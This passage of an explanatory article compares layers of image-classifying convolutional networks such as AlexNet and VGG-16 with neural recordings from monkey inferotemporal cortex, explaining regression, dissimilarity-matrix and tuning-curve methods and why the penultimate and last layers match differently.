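# Which layers of image-classifying convolutional networks best match monkey inferotemporal cortex

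## Inferotemporal cortex, the layers of a network and the ways to compare them

Inferotemporal cortex (IT) is a region of the monkey's temporal lobe and the last area of the ventral visual stream, the chain of cortical areas that primates use to recognise objects by sight. Convolutional neural networks are computer models that pass an image through a series of layers and produce a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "banana" or "scooter". In 2014 neuroscientists reported that the late layers of such networks, which engineers had built to classify photographs, resemble IT more closely than earlier models of vision did. Many researchers have since treated the penultimate layer, the one just before the category scores, as the network's counterpart of IT. In some experiments, however, the best match was the last layer, the third-last, or the deepest convolutional layer. This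 disagreement comes partly from differences between the brain and the networks, and partly from how each experimenter defined a match.

### The ventral stream

*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) traces the signal from the retina through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, and on through V2 and V4 to IT. Each area begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye. According to the summary in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, neurons in V1 respond to short edges of a particular orientation, those in V4 to the curvature of an object's boundary, and those in IT to more complex shapes over a larger part of the visual field. V4 supplies most of IT's visual input.

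A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can change the neuron's firing. The review *The inferior temporal cortex* (2002) reports that receptive fields in IT are large, usually include the centre of gaze and often extend to both sides of it. Their sizes vary widely. Three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite found mean sizes of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees of visual angle, with standard deviations of roughly half the mean.

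Most IT neurons do not respond only to one category of object, such as faces or chairs. One typical neuron in the review by DiCarlo and colleagues responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object pictures and dropped below its resting rate for some of the others, and the effective pictures had no obvious feature in common. When an experimenter moves or enlarges the objects, an IT neuron's firing rate changes, but the objects that drove it best mostly still do, a property called tolerance. Because of this tolerance, a weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to tell which object is present across moderate changes of position, size and background. A weighted sum of responses from earlier areas works much less well.

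IT is also not uniform. Its posterior part contains a crude map of the visual field, but anatomists have found no such map in the central and anterior parts, and DiCarlo and colleagues leave open whether IT is a single area. IT contains networks of patches specialised for particular classes of object. The best known has six face patches in each hemisphere, and *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* notes that responses depend progressively less on viewing angle from the posterior patches to the anterior ones. A search for the one layer that matches IT therefore averages over these differences, and recordings from the posterior and anterior ends might well match different layers best.

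### AlexNet, VGG-16 and the names of their layers

Most of the experiments use one of two networks. One of them, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers.

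The input is a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels (the paper gives 224, which does not fit the sizes of the later layers). The first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 × 11 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels. At each position, every filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, and a rectifier sets negative results to zero. This produces a 55 × 55 grid with 96 units at each point, or 290,400 units. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, then shrinks the grid to 27 × 27. Layer 2 applies 256 filters to that grid, and a second pooling step reduces it to 13 × 13. Layers 3, 4 and 5 keep this grid size and have 384, 384 and 256 filters. A last pooling step reduces the grid to 6 × 6, with 256 values at each point, or 9,216 values.

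In the layers described so far, every unit has a position on the grid and depends on only part of the image. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before, so it has no position on the grid. Layers 6 and 7 each have 4,096 such units, again with a rectifier. Layer 8 has 1,000, one for each category, and a final operation, the softmax, turns their scores into probabilities that add up to one. The connections from the grid to layer 6 account for about 38 million of the network's 60 million parameters.

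VGG-16 ends in the same fully connected layers, of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, but has more convolutional layers before them. To isolate the effect of depth, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used 3 × 3 filters throughout and kept adding layers. The 16-layer version has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 filters per layer, and it halves the grid's width and height after each group, from 224 × 224 down to 7 × 7. Three consecutive 3 × 3 layers cover the same 7 × 7 patch as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, but they apply three rectifiers instead of one and use 27 weights for every 49 in the single layer.

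The literature has several names for these last three layers:

| Name used here | Usual label in both networks | AlexNet, counted from the input | VGG-16, counted from the input | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | fc8 | layer 8 | layer 16 | 1,000 |
| Penultimate layer | fc7 | layer 7 | layer 15 | 4,096 |
| Third-last layer | fc6 | layer 6 | layer 14 | 4,096 |

The "fc" labels come from AlexNet's numbering, and researchers kept them for VGG-16 although the numbers no longer match the layers' positions. Labels that count back from the end are more confusing. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, call fc6 the "second to last hidden layer" because they do not count the output as hidden. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, uses "second-last" for fc7. The most confusing labels are in Yamins, Hong and colleagues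 (2014), *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. Their network does not produce category scores, so they trained separate classifiers on its output. Its "top" layer therefore corresponds to fc7 in AlexNet, and what they call its penultimate layer, which they matched to V4, is one step earlier.

### The argument from position

Tripp gives the usual reason for comparing IT with the penultimate layer in particular. The layer comes just before classification, much as IT neurons matter for categorising objects, and IT neurons also carry a good deal of information besides category. On this view, each is the last rich description of the image before it is reduced to a label.

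DiCarlo and colleagues picture a neuron downstream of IT that fires if a weighted sum of IT responses passes a threshold. A category score in fc8 is likewise a weighted sum of the responses of the 4,096 units in fc7. Engineers also treat the penultimate layer as a general description of an image. Simonyan and Zisserman removed the last layer of their networks, trained linear classifiers on the remaining 4,096 outputs, and got excellent results on image collections that the networks had not been trained on.

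This is a weak argument for choosing one layer over its neighbours, though. Donahue and colleagues ran a similar test on their version of AlexNet with Caltech-101, a set of pictures from 101 object categories. Their best classifier reached 86.9% accuracy on fc6 and 85.5% on fc7, both well ahead of the last convolutional layer. So fc6 is at least as good a general description, and some neuroscientists use it. For example, *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* uses a map of "object space" whose two axes are the main directions of variation in fc6. It is also not known whether the brain's decision is just one weighted sum beyond IT. The penultimate layer's position makes it a sensible first guess, but even Tripp, who accepted the argument, added the layers on either side of it. Only measurements can settle the question, and there are three main kinds.

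### Regression from units to neurons

The most common method tries to build each recorded neuron out of network units. For image *i*, the predicted response is

ŷ(i) = b + w₁x₁(i) + w₂x₂(i) + … + wₙxₙ(i)

where x₁ to xₙ are the responses of the layer's units and the constant b and the weights w are chosen to fit the neuron on one set of images. The experimenter then freezes the weights, predicts the responses to new images and computes r², the squared correlation between prediction and recording. This is the layer's neural predictivity for that neuron.

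A raw r² is unfair to the model, because a neuron fires differently each time the same image appears and no model can predict the part that does not repeat. The usual correction divides by the neuron's reliability R, the share of the variance in its average response that does repeat:

explained variance (%) = 100 × r² / R

To estimate R, researchers randomly split the presentations of each image into two halves, average the responses in each half and correlate the two sets of averages. If that correlation is h, the Spearman–Brown formula gives R = 2h / (1 + h) for the full set. With h = 0.6, R is 0.75, so a raw r² of 0.30 corresponds to 40% of the explainable variance. Yamins and colleagues made a similar correction for trial-to-trial variability. They used spike counts from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared and gave each layer the median score over all recorded sites.

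Before the softmax, each fc8 score is a weighted sum of fc7 units plus a constant, so any weighted sum of the scores is also a weighted sum of fc7 units plus a constant. Given enough images, a linear regression from fc7 therefore cannot do worse than one from fc8, regardless of how IT responds. With few images it can, because 4,096 weights are easier to overfit than 1,000. There is no such guarantee for fc6 and fc7, because a rectifier lies between them.

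### Dissimilarity matrices

The second method requires no fitting. For every pair of images, the experimenter computes how differently a population responds to the two and enters the result in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The dissimilarity may be the Euclidean distance between the two response patterns or one minus their correlation. The experimenter makes one RDM for the neurons and another for the layer's units. A rank correlation between the two RDMs then shows whether images that are far apart in IT are also far apart in the layer.

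Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, chose this method because a regression with so many weights needs many extra images and assumptions to constrain the fit. An RDM needs only one set of images, but it relies on the assumption that the recorded neurons are a fair sample of the population and so preserve its distances.

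Noise limits this score too. In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) estimated the noise ceiling by randomly splitting 119 IT neurons into two groups, correlating the RDMs of the two groups and applying the Spearman–Brown formula. They repeated this 10,000 times. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte could estimate a ceiling for their human brain scans but not for their monkey data, which came from only two animals. Readers can therefore use the monkey scores to rank the layers, but not to judge how close the best layer comes to a perfect match.

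### A toy case in which the two methods disagree

Suppose four pictures differ in an object's shape and position. Neuron 1 and unit 1 respond to changes in shape, while neuron 2 and unit 2 respond to changes in position. The neurons differ from the units only in how strongly they respond.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
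| C | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 2 | 3 | 20 |

Regression gives a perfect score. Neuron 1's response is ten times unit 1's, and neuron 2's is a tenth of unit 2's, so weights fitted on pictures A, B and C predict both neurons' responses to picture D exactly.

The Euclidean distances between the pictures look quite different:

| Pair | Distance in the neurons | Distance in the units |
|---|---|---|
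| A–B | 10.2 | 20.0 |
| A–C | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| A–D | 30.0 | 10.4 |
| B–C | 10.4 | 30.0 |
| B–D | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| C–D | 10.2 | 20.0 |

For the neurons, the most distant pair is A and D, which differ most in shape, while for the units it is B and C, which differ most in position. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.64, so the two units are a very poor model of the neurons by this method, even though they are a perfect model by the other.

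Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte use the term reweighting for this kind of change, which stretches some axes of the space and squeezes others. Regression undoes reweighting without penalty, but a comparison of RDMs counts it as an error. Which method is fairer depends on the question. If the brain areas after IT read it through weighted sums, they can amplify a faint signal as easily as a regression can, so the presence of the information matters more than its strength. But if position affects a layer's responses much more than shape does, and the opposite is true in IT, the layer is a poor model of IT and regression will not reveal the difference. If all distances between responses in the two RDMs agree exactly, up to a common scale, regression also fits perfectly, because one set of responses is then a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of the other.

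Some studies combine the methods. Yamins and colleagues first fitted their network's units to the IT sites and then built an RDM from the fitted responses. A high score on this test means that the layer can be reweighted to match the geometry of IT, which is a weaker finding than a match without reweighting.

### Tuning curves of single units

The third method draws on the oldest approach of the three, in which an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as its size or the angle of view, and plots a single neuron's response against it. Tripp did the same with single units of AlexNet and VGG-16. Without fitting any weights, he compared the curves with published ones from IT by their width, their number of peaks and how these features vary across the population.

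This is in one respect the strictest comparison, because it depends on how a population distributes information across individual cells. In the toy case, we can replace the two neurons with two units, one proportional to their sum and the other to their difference. That is a rotation with a reflection, so with suitable scaling every distance stays the same, and regression and the Euclidean RDM both still give a perfect match. But neuron 2 responded most to picture B, while both new units respond most to D. A layer can therefore hold the same information as IT, in the same geometry, and contain no unit that behaves like an IT neuron.

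The method has its own weaknesses. The result can depend on which units the experimenter plots, and for many of his curves Tripp used the first ten or thirty units whose peak response passed a threshold. He also had to approximate the original stimuli. A network has no fixed number of pixels per degree of visual angle, so an object that fills a third of the image has no definite size in degrees. For position, he avoided this problem by dividing the spread of the preferred positions by the width of the curves, which cancels out the unknown scale.

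## Predicting IT neurons from the top layer of a network

Much of the early evidence for matching IT to a late network layer comes from two papers that James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT published in 2014. Both used regression to predict the responses of recorded sites from network units, and both used recordings from the same two macaques. Neither compared the late layers of an ImageNet network with one another, so they support the penultimate layer in particular only indirectly.

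### Thousands of candidate networks

Yamins and colleagues made 5,760 pictures from three-dimensional models of objects in eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They placed each object on a randomly chosen natural scene, so that the background gave no clue to the category, and varied the object's position, size and pose. In the hardest pictures, objects could be rotated by up to 180 degrees on any axis, vary considerably in size and appear anywhere in the frame. The monkeys saw each picture for 100 milliseconds while electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Such a site picks up spikes from several neighbouring neurons, so the "IT neurons" in this literature are often small clusters.

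The large variation matters because a model that does well only on pictures with little variation could resemble V4 as much as IT. When the objects barely varied, a linear classifier trained on the V4 sites sorted the pictures as well as one trained on the IT sites, and about as well as people did. With large variation, the V4 classifier's accuracy dropped steeply, while the IT classifier still did about as well as people.

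The candidates were nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks of one to three layers. Each had 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of layers, the size of the receptive fields and the form of pooling. The filter weights were random numbers from a range fixed by one of these settings, whereas AlexNet learned its filters from labelled photographs. Yamins and colleagues drew 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 with an automatic search for networks that categorised well, and found 1,876 with a search for networks that predicted IT well.

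The more accurately a linear classifier could sort the pictures from a network's output layer, the more of the variance at the IT sites a regression from that layer tended to explain. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the search for good categorisers, although that search used no neural data. Its best networks also predicted IT as well as the best ones from the search for good predictors. No single network setting tracked IT predictivity nearly as closely as accuracy did, which is evidence against simpler explanations such as the size of the receptive fields in the top layer.

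However, this correlation holds between networks, and always at the output. It is a reason to choose a network that categorises well, but not to prefer any particular layer within it.

### The HMO model and its four layers

Because better categorisers seemed to predict IT better, Yamins and colleagues built a much better one. They used hierarchical modular optimisation (HMO), a procedure that searches among combinations of deeper networks and adds components that reduce the errors of those already chosen. Yamins and Hong had introduced the procedure earlier in *Hierarchical Modular Optimization of Convolutional Networks Achieves Representations Similar to Macaque IT*. The search used a separate set of pictures, with different objects, categories and backgrounds from the test pictures. It produced a network with four layers and 1,250 outputs, usually called the HMO model. A linear classifier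 trained on those outputs was as accurate on the test pictures as one trained on the IT sites.

Each layer of the HMO model predicted IT better than the one before. The top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median site, nearly twice as much as the best of the older models. One of those older models, HMAX, a well-known model of the ventral stream, did not predict IT significantly better than a simple model of V2. The lower HMO layers could predict a site's responses only over a limited range of poses and positions, and this range widened from layer to layer.

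In V4, by contrast, the third layer did best, predicting 51.7% of the explainable variance, significantly more than the top or bottom layer. The top layer's success in IT is therefore not just due to later layers predicting all neural responses better.

This result does not show how well the penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier predicts IT neurons. The HMO model's top layer has the same role, but its network has half as many layers as AlexNet and came from a search over settings and filter statistics on rendered objects, not from training on labelled photographs. Predictivity rose up to the top layer, but there were no further layers to test, and another layer might have done better or worse.

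The HMO model has only four layers, so the steps between them are coarse. Its top layer best matches IT, and the layer just below best matches V4. AlexNet ends with three fully connected layers, and we cannot tell from a four-layer network which of them is closest to IT.

### A control with perfect knowledge of the categories

The HMO model might predict IT responses well only because it separates categories. Many IT sites respond more to some categories than to others, so any model that separates the categories will predict those sites to some extent, even if it has nothing else in common with IT. To test this, Yamins and colleagues replaced the network with an ideal observer, a hypothetical model that has the correct category label for every picture.

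A little arithmetic shows the most that such labels can explain. If the label is all there is to go on, the best prediction for a picture is the site's average response to its category, so every chair gets the same prediction. The variance of a site's repeatable responses has two parts:

total variance = variance of the category averages + average variance within the categories

Category labels can explain only the variance of a site's average responses to each category. Suppose a site fires 30 spikes per second for a face on the left, and 10 for a face on the right or a chair on either side. The averages are 20 for faces and 10 for chairs. If all four cases are equally common, the total variance is 75 and the variance of the averages is 25. Perfect category labels therefore explain a third of this site's variance, and the rest depends on where the face is.

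In the real recordings, the ideal observer predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the HMO model did. Labels can explain all the variance between categories, so some of what the HMO model predicted must be differences between pictures of the same category. The ideal observer was also far off the trend linking accuracy to predictivity, because it categorised perfectly but was a mediocre model of IT. Accuracy alone therefore does not make a model resemble IT. The labels explained practically none of the variance in V4.

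"Non-category structure" here includes differences between two pictures of animals in which animal they show and in its position, size, pose and background. This control does not separate these possibilities, but experiments that decode position and size from IT do.

The control also doesn't show that the last layer of a classifier, fc8, is a poor model of IT. It shows only that a list of correct labels is. Every scooter has the same label, but the "scooter" score in fc8 changes as the scooter turns or shrinks, and so do the other 999 category scores. Fc8 therefore varies a good deal within categories, and some of that variation might match the variation in IT.

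### Two ImageNet networks, with one layer from each

Later in 2014, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues added networks trained on ImageNet to the comparison in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*. They left out boats and used 1,960 of the high-variation pictures from the other seven categories, with seven objects per category and 40 pictures of each object. They tested the HMO model, AlexNet, and a similar eight-layer network by Zeiler and Fergus that had outperformed AlexNet on ImageNet.

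| | HMO model | AlexNet | Zeiler–Fergus network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Source of training pictures | Rendered objects on random backgrounds | ImageNet: about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, then the 1,000 competition categories | ImageNet: the 1,000 competition categories |
| Features in this study | 1,250 from the top layer | 4,096 from the penultimate layer | 4,096 from the penultimate layer, averaged over ten crops of each picture |
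| Other layers in the comparison with IT | None here; all four in the earlier paper | None | None |

They mainly asked whether the networks' features support categorisation as well as IT does. A direct comparison would favour the networks, which have thousands of noiseless features, while the experimenters had only 168 noisy sites. They therefore compared 80 features from each network with 80 IT sites. They also added random noise to the features, with a variance that grew with the size of the response, as it did in the recordings. If anything, they added too much noise, because the same artificial noise reduced accuracy from the IT responses more than real noise did.

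With this correction, the Zeiler–Fergus features supported categorisation as well as the IT sites did. AlexNet and the HMO model did somewhat worse than IT but better than V4. Cadieu and colleagues also isolated 40 single neurons in IT, whose responses were noisier, and matched the networks to those. Both ImageNet networks then did better than IT.

Cadieu and colleagues predicted the responses of IT sites using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, which they fitted on 80% of the pictures and tested on the rest. AlexNet and the Zeiler–Fergus network both predicted IT better than the HMO model did, but even the Zeiler–Fergus features failed to explain more than 40% of the explainable variance. They then predicted the same IT sites from the 128 V4 sites instead of a network, and V4 did about as well as the networks.

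V4 predicts IT about as well as the penultimate layers do, even though it is an earlier stage than IT and supports categorisation of these pictures far less well. A predictivity score of this size therefore does not show that a layer corresponds to IT rather than to an earlier stage of processing.

Two caveats apply to comparing the networks with V4. V4 and IT are in the same brains, and Cadieu and colleagues suggest that V4 may therefore predict some IT activity unrelated to the image. V4 and the networks also seem to explain partly different things. Across the IT sites, the scores from V4 correlated at only 0.48 with those from the Zeiler–Fergus network, while the scores from the two ImageNet networks correlated at 0.96.

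### The gap that a fitted map removes

Cadieu and colleagues also compared RDMs. They first averaged the responses over the pictures of each of the 49 objects, and estimated the noise ceiling from the agreement between two halves of the IT sites. The RDMs of AlexNet and the Zeiler–Fergus network resembled the IT RDM more than the V4 RDM did, but fell short of the ceiling. The RDM of the HMO model was only about as similar to the IT RDM as the V4 RDM was.

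Fitting the features to the IT sites first, as Yamins and colleagues had done, closed the gap for both ImageNet networks. In that earlier study, the HMO model's fitted RDM had also come close to the noise ceiling, and the match held for objects and whole categories not used in the fitting. Yamins and colleagues inferred that much of the variance the model missed at single sites may not matter for recognising objects.

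That inference is reasonable for a readout that can reweight IT's responses, but the gap measured without fitting still matters. Even without a fitted map, averaging over an object's pictures removes much of the effect of position, size and pose, so the comparison mostly measures how far apart the objects' average responses are. It would not reveal, for example, a layer whose responses depend far too much or too little on position.

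### What the choice of the penultimate layer rested on

Cadieu and colleagues followed engineering practice in using the penultimate layer. They did not test fc6, fc8 or the last convolutional layer on the same images and recording sites. Their results therefore show that the penultimate layer is a good model of IT compared with HMAX and the simple models of V1 and V2, but not that it is better than the layers next to it. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte were the first to test all of AlexNet's layers, but they used a different set of images and compared RDMs.

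Both studies summarize their regression results with the median over all 168 sites, which treats IT as one population. A layer's median could not show whether some sites were closest to the third-last layer and others to the penultimate one. Both studies also briefly showed the monkeys rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds while they looked at a fixed point. Such pictures are good for separating tolerant models from intolerant ones, but the layer that does best on them need not do best on ordinary photographs.

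### The same recordings in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these recordings as a benchmark. The public version, often labelled MajajHong2015, has 3,200 pictures and 168 IT sites. It is available through Brain-Score, a platform for comparing vision models with the brain. The Brain Encoding Response Generator's *brainscore vision* tool fits regression weights to the data and then simulates the IT responses to any new picture. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) used the sites to compare forward prediction, from network units to neurons, with reverse prediction, from neurons to units.

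The largest recent comparison, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested more than 600 networks on these and seven other sets of brain data. For each network and brain area, it fitted a regression from every candidate layer and kept the layer that predicted best in cross-validation on the training pictures, rather than assuming which layer to use, as earlier work had. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy correlated with predictivity at 0.83 in IT and 0.70 in V4. The trend from 2014 extends to much larger and more accurate networks, although it flattens at the highest accuracies. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, a 2024 study of over 600 models, had already found that the match to the brain levels off with scale while the match to behaviour keeps improving.

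More recently, Gokce and colleagues reported a score of about 0.72 on these recordings for ViT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another). Fine-tuning it on brain data from other experiments had added only about 0.01. The score is a noise-corrected correlation averaged over V4 and IT. Its square, about 0.52, suggests that the network explains roughly half of the explainable variance. That is close to the 48.5% from 2014, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the averaging, the pictures and the noise correction all differ.

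Scores are higher on a newer set of recordings from V1, V4 and IT, which has 22,248 pictures for fitting the weights. The average over the three areas is 0.80 with a linear regression and 0.85 with a more flexible map. The number of pictures may partly explain the higher scores, since Gokce and colleagues found that scores rise steadily as more pictures are used for fitting. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging such scores against how well one animal's responses match another's.

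On the same recordings, a different measure reverses the trend with accuracy. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, took two categories at a time, such as chairs and tables. They found the axis that best separates the two in a monkey's V4 and IT responses, and did the same in the penultimate layer of a network. They then correlated the pictures' positions on the two axes, which shows whether the chairs that fall closest to the tables in the network also do so in the monkey's cortex. The average correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys, but only 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 ImageNet networks. More accurate networks matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match.

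This is compatible with the regression results, because a regression can draw on any variation in a layer, including variation unrelated to the categories, while Qian and colleagues count only the variation along the axis that separates each pair. Gokce and colleagues also selected the best layer for each area, whereas Qian and colleagues used the penultimate layer throughout. Some of the decline could therefore be specific to that layer, and an earlier layer of the more accurate networks might agree better with the monkeys.

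## All eight layers of AlexNet against the geometry of IT

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RDMs to compare all eight layers of AlexNet on the same images against the same IT recordings, which the two MIT studies had not done. The sixth and seventh layers matched monkey IT equally well, and the eighth matched it less well than the second convolutional layer did. IT also separated broad categories, such as animate and inanimate things, more sharply than any layer of AlexNet did.

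### The images and the recordings

The brain data came from *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), in which two monkeys and four people saw the same 92 colour images. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used these images and four more that only the people saw. Half of the 96 images show human and animal faces and bodies, and the other half show natural and artificial inanimate things. Each object appears alone in the centre of a grey background, at the same size.

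The monkeys saw each image for 105 milliseconds, with no gap before the next one, while an electrode recorded from one cell at a time. The recordings covered 674 neurons in anterior IT, which is one end of the region. The MIT recordings instead came from multi-neuron sites. Each neuron's response was its average firing rate in a 140-millisecond window that began 71 milliseconds after the image appeared. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recorded human responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They used the 316 voxels (cubes of tissue about two millimetres wide) in IT that responded most to images.

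In both monkeys and people, responses clustered by category. Animate things were separate from inanimate ones, and among animate things, faces were separate from bodies. The face cluster included animal faces that look very different from human ones. The finer similarities within each category also agreed between the two species.

The dissimilarity in every RDM is one minus the correlation between the response patterns to two images. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared RDMs with Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation. When two pairs of images are compared, such as face–hand and face–teapot, two RDMs agree if the same pair is more dissimilar in both. τ_A is the share of comparisons in which the RDMs agree minus the share in which they disagree. If there are no ties, a value of 0.29 means they agree in 64.5% of comparisons and disagree in 35.5%.

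### The match at each layer

| AlexNet layer | Monkey IT (τ_A) | Human IT (τ_A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2, convolutional | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 3, convolutional | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 4, convolutional | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5, convolutional | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 6, third-last (fc6) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 7, penultimate (fc7) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 8, last (fc8) | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The match to IT rises almost steadily up to fc6 and fc7, then falls sharply at the last layer. In the monkeys, fc6 and fc7 tie at 0.29, and in people fc7 is ahead by 0.01, too little to choose between them. The last layer is about level with the second convolutional layer in people. In the monkeys it scores below that layer and hardly more than the 0.17 for a plain silhouette of the object, which Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte tested as a simple baseline.

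The fully connected layers' lead over the convolutional ones is less certain in the monkeys than it looks in the table. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also tested a combination of 27 older models, most of them untrained or trained without category labels. In the monkeys it scored 0.25, the same as AlexNet's fourth layer and not significantly lower than fc7's 0.29. In people it scored 0.17, significantly lower than fc7.

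No layer reached the noise ceiling for human IT, which lies between 0.26 and 0.48, though fc7 came close to the lower bound. The order of the layers was slightly different in the fusiform face area, a part of the human ventral stream that responds strongly to faces. There, fc6 scored 0.12 and fc7 scored 0.09, and only fc6 was clearly within that area's noise ceiling. The gap is small, but it is consistent with different parts of IT matching different layers.

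### How a linear map can spoil the match

Because each category score before the softmax is a weighted sum of fc7 units plus a constant, a regression from the last layer can never beat one from the penultimate layer, given enough images. If x stands for the responses in fc7 and s for the scores, then

s = Wx + b

where W is a table of 1,000 × 4,096 trained weights and b holds one constant for each category. A regression from the scores with weights v is thus a regression from fc7 with weights Wᵀv. Such weights fill at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions of fc7, so a regression from fc7 can also predict responses that no weighted sum of the scores can.

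*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives a formula that shows why stretching a layer's responses makes no difference to this kind of fit:

R² = ‖QᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

Here X holds the neurons' responses with their averages subtracted, and ‖X‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span all the response profiles that weighted sums of the layer's units can produce. Making one unit's responses ten times larger doesn't change the set of possible weighted sums, so R² stays the same.

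Distances do depend on such stretching. For the scores, the squared Euclidean distance between pictures *i* and *j* is

d²(i, j) = σ₁²δ₁² + σ₂²δ₂² + σ₃²δ₃² + …

where each δ is the difference between the two pictures along one of a set of perpendicular directions in fc7, and each σ is the factor by which W stretches that direction. In fc7 itself, every σ equals 1. In the scores, at least 3,096 of the 4,096 factors are zero, so any difference between two pictures along those directions disappears. Dissimilarities based on correlation also adjust for each picture's mean and overall response, but unequal stretching changes them too. An RDM comparison can ignore rotations and uniform scaling, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains, but W is generally neither. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) makes the same contrast between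 regression and linear CKA, a similarity measure that under certain conditions is equivalent to a form of RDM comparison. CKA depends on how strongly both systems respond along each direction.

The match can therefore rise or fall at the output. In the toy case from the first section, the first neuron's response is ten times the first unit's, and the second neuron's is a tenth of the second unit's. If the two units are a network's penultimate layer and its last layer applies these multiples, the rank correlation with the neurons' RDM rises from −0.64 to 1 between the two layers. If the penultimate layer instead has the neurons' responses and the last layer has the units', the correlation falls from 1 to −0.64. In both cases, a regression from either layer predicts the neurons' responses perfectly.

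The scores may lack some information about IT responses, because W removes so many directions. But the fall from 0.29 to 0.18 in monkey IT does not show this, since the same fall could occur if W only stretched the directions in the wrong proportions.

The training task is a likely reason for the wrong proportions. Training rewards AlexNet for scoring the correct category above the other 999, regardless of whether it mistakes a terrier for a wolf or for a teapot. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with human IT and found that the match declined sharply towards the output in most of them. They suggest that training towards a single correct category leads the late layers to lose degrees of similarity between images. The ImageNet categories also suit these images poorly, because they include more than a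 hundred breeds of dog but no category for human faces.

### Limited data, penalties and the softmax

The guarantee for regression no longer holds in real experiments, which have few images. With 92 images, a regression on either 1,000 scores or 4,096 units can usually reproduce a neuron's responses exactly. A perfect fit to those images is therefore no evidence for either layer, and how well the regression predicts responses to new images depends on how the experimenter constrains the weights.

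The penalty in ridge regression, which grows with the sum of the squared weights, affects the two layers differently. If W stretches a direction by a factor σ, a regression from the scores needs weights only 1/σ as large to use it, so the penalty is 1/σ² as large as it would be in fc7, or a ninth as large for a direction that W triples. With little data, a regression from the scores therefore favours the directions that W amplifies, mainly those that separate the trained categories. If IT responses vary mostly along these directions, the last layer can predict responses to new images better than the penultimate layer does, even though it contains no extra information. It will do worse if they vary along directions that W shrinks or removes.

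The softmax complicates matters further. It replaces each score with

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀₀₀))

The softmax is not linear, so a regression from the probabilities could in principle predict something that no weighted sum of fc7 units can. In practice, the softmax also makes many differences between scores very small. For example, scores of 10, 5 and 4 for three categories become probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. Swapping the second and third scores hardly changes the probabilities, although the network now ranks a different category second.

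In the extreme case, where a network is certain about every image, each response pattern would have a single 1 and 999 zeros, and the dissimilarity between any two images with different labels would be 1.001. In the RDM, a terrier would be exactly as far from a wolf as from a teapot, which would leave almost no ranking for τ_A to compare.

This matters for the table because Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte call layer 8 the "scores" but describe its output as probabilities after the softmax. If they used the probabilities, the softmax may have caused some of the fall. It probably didn't cause all of it, because Storrs and colleagues still saw the decline in human IT when they used the output of the final fully connected layer, before the softmax.

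### The categoricality index

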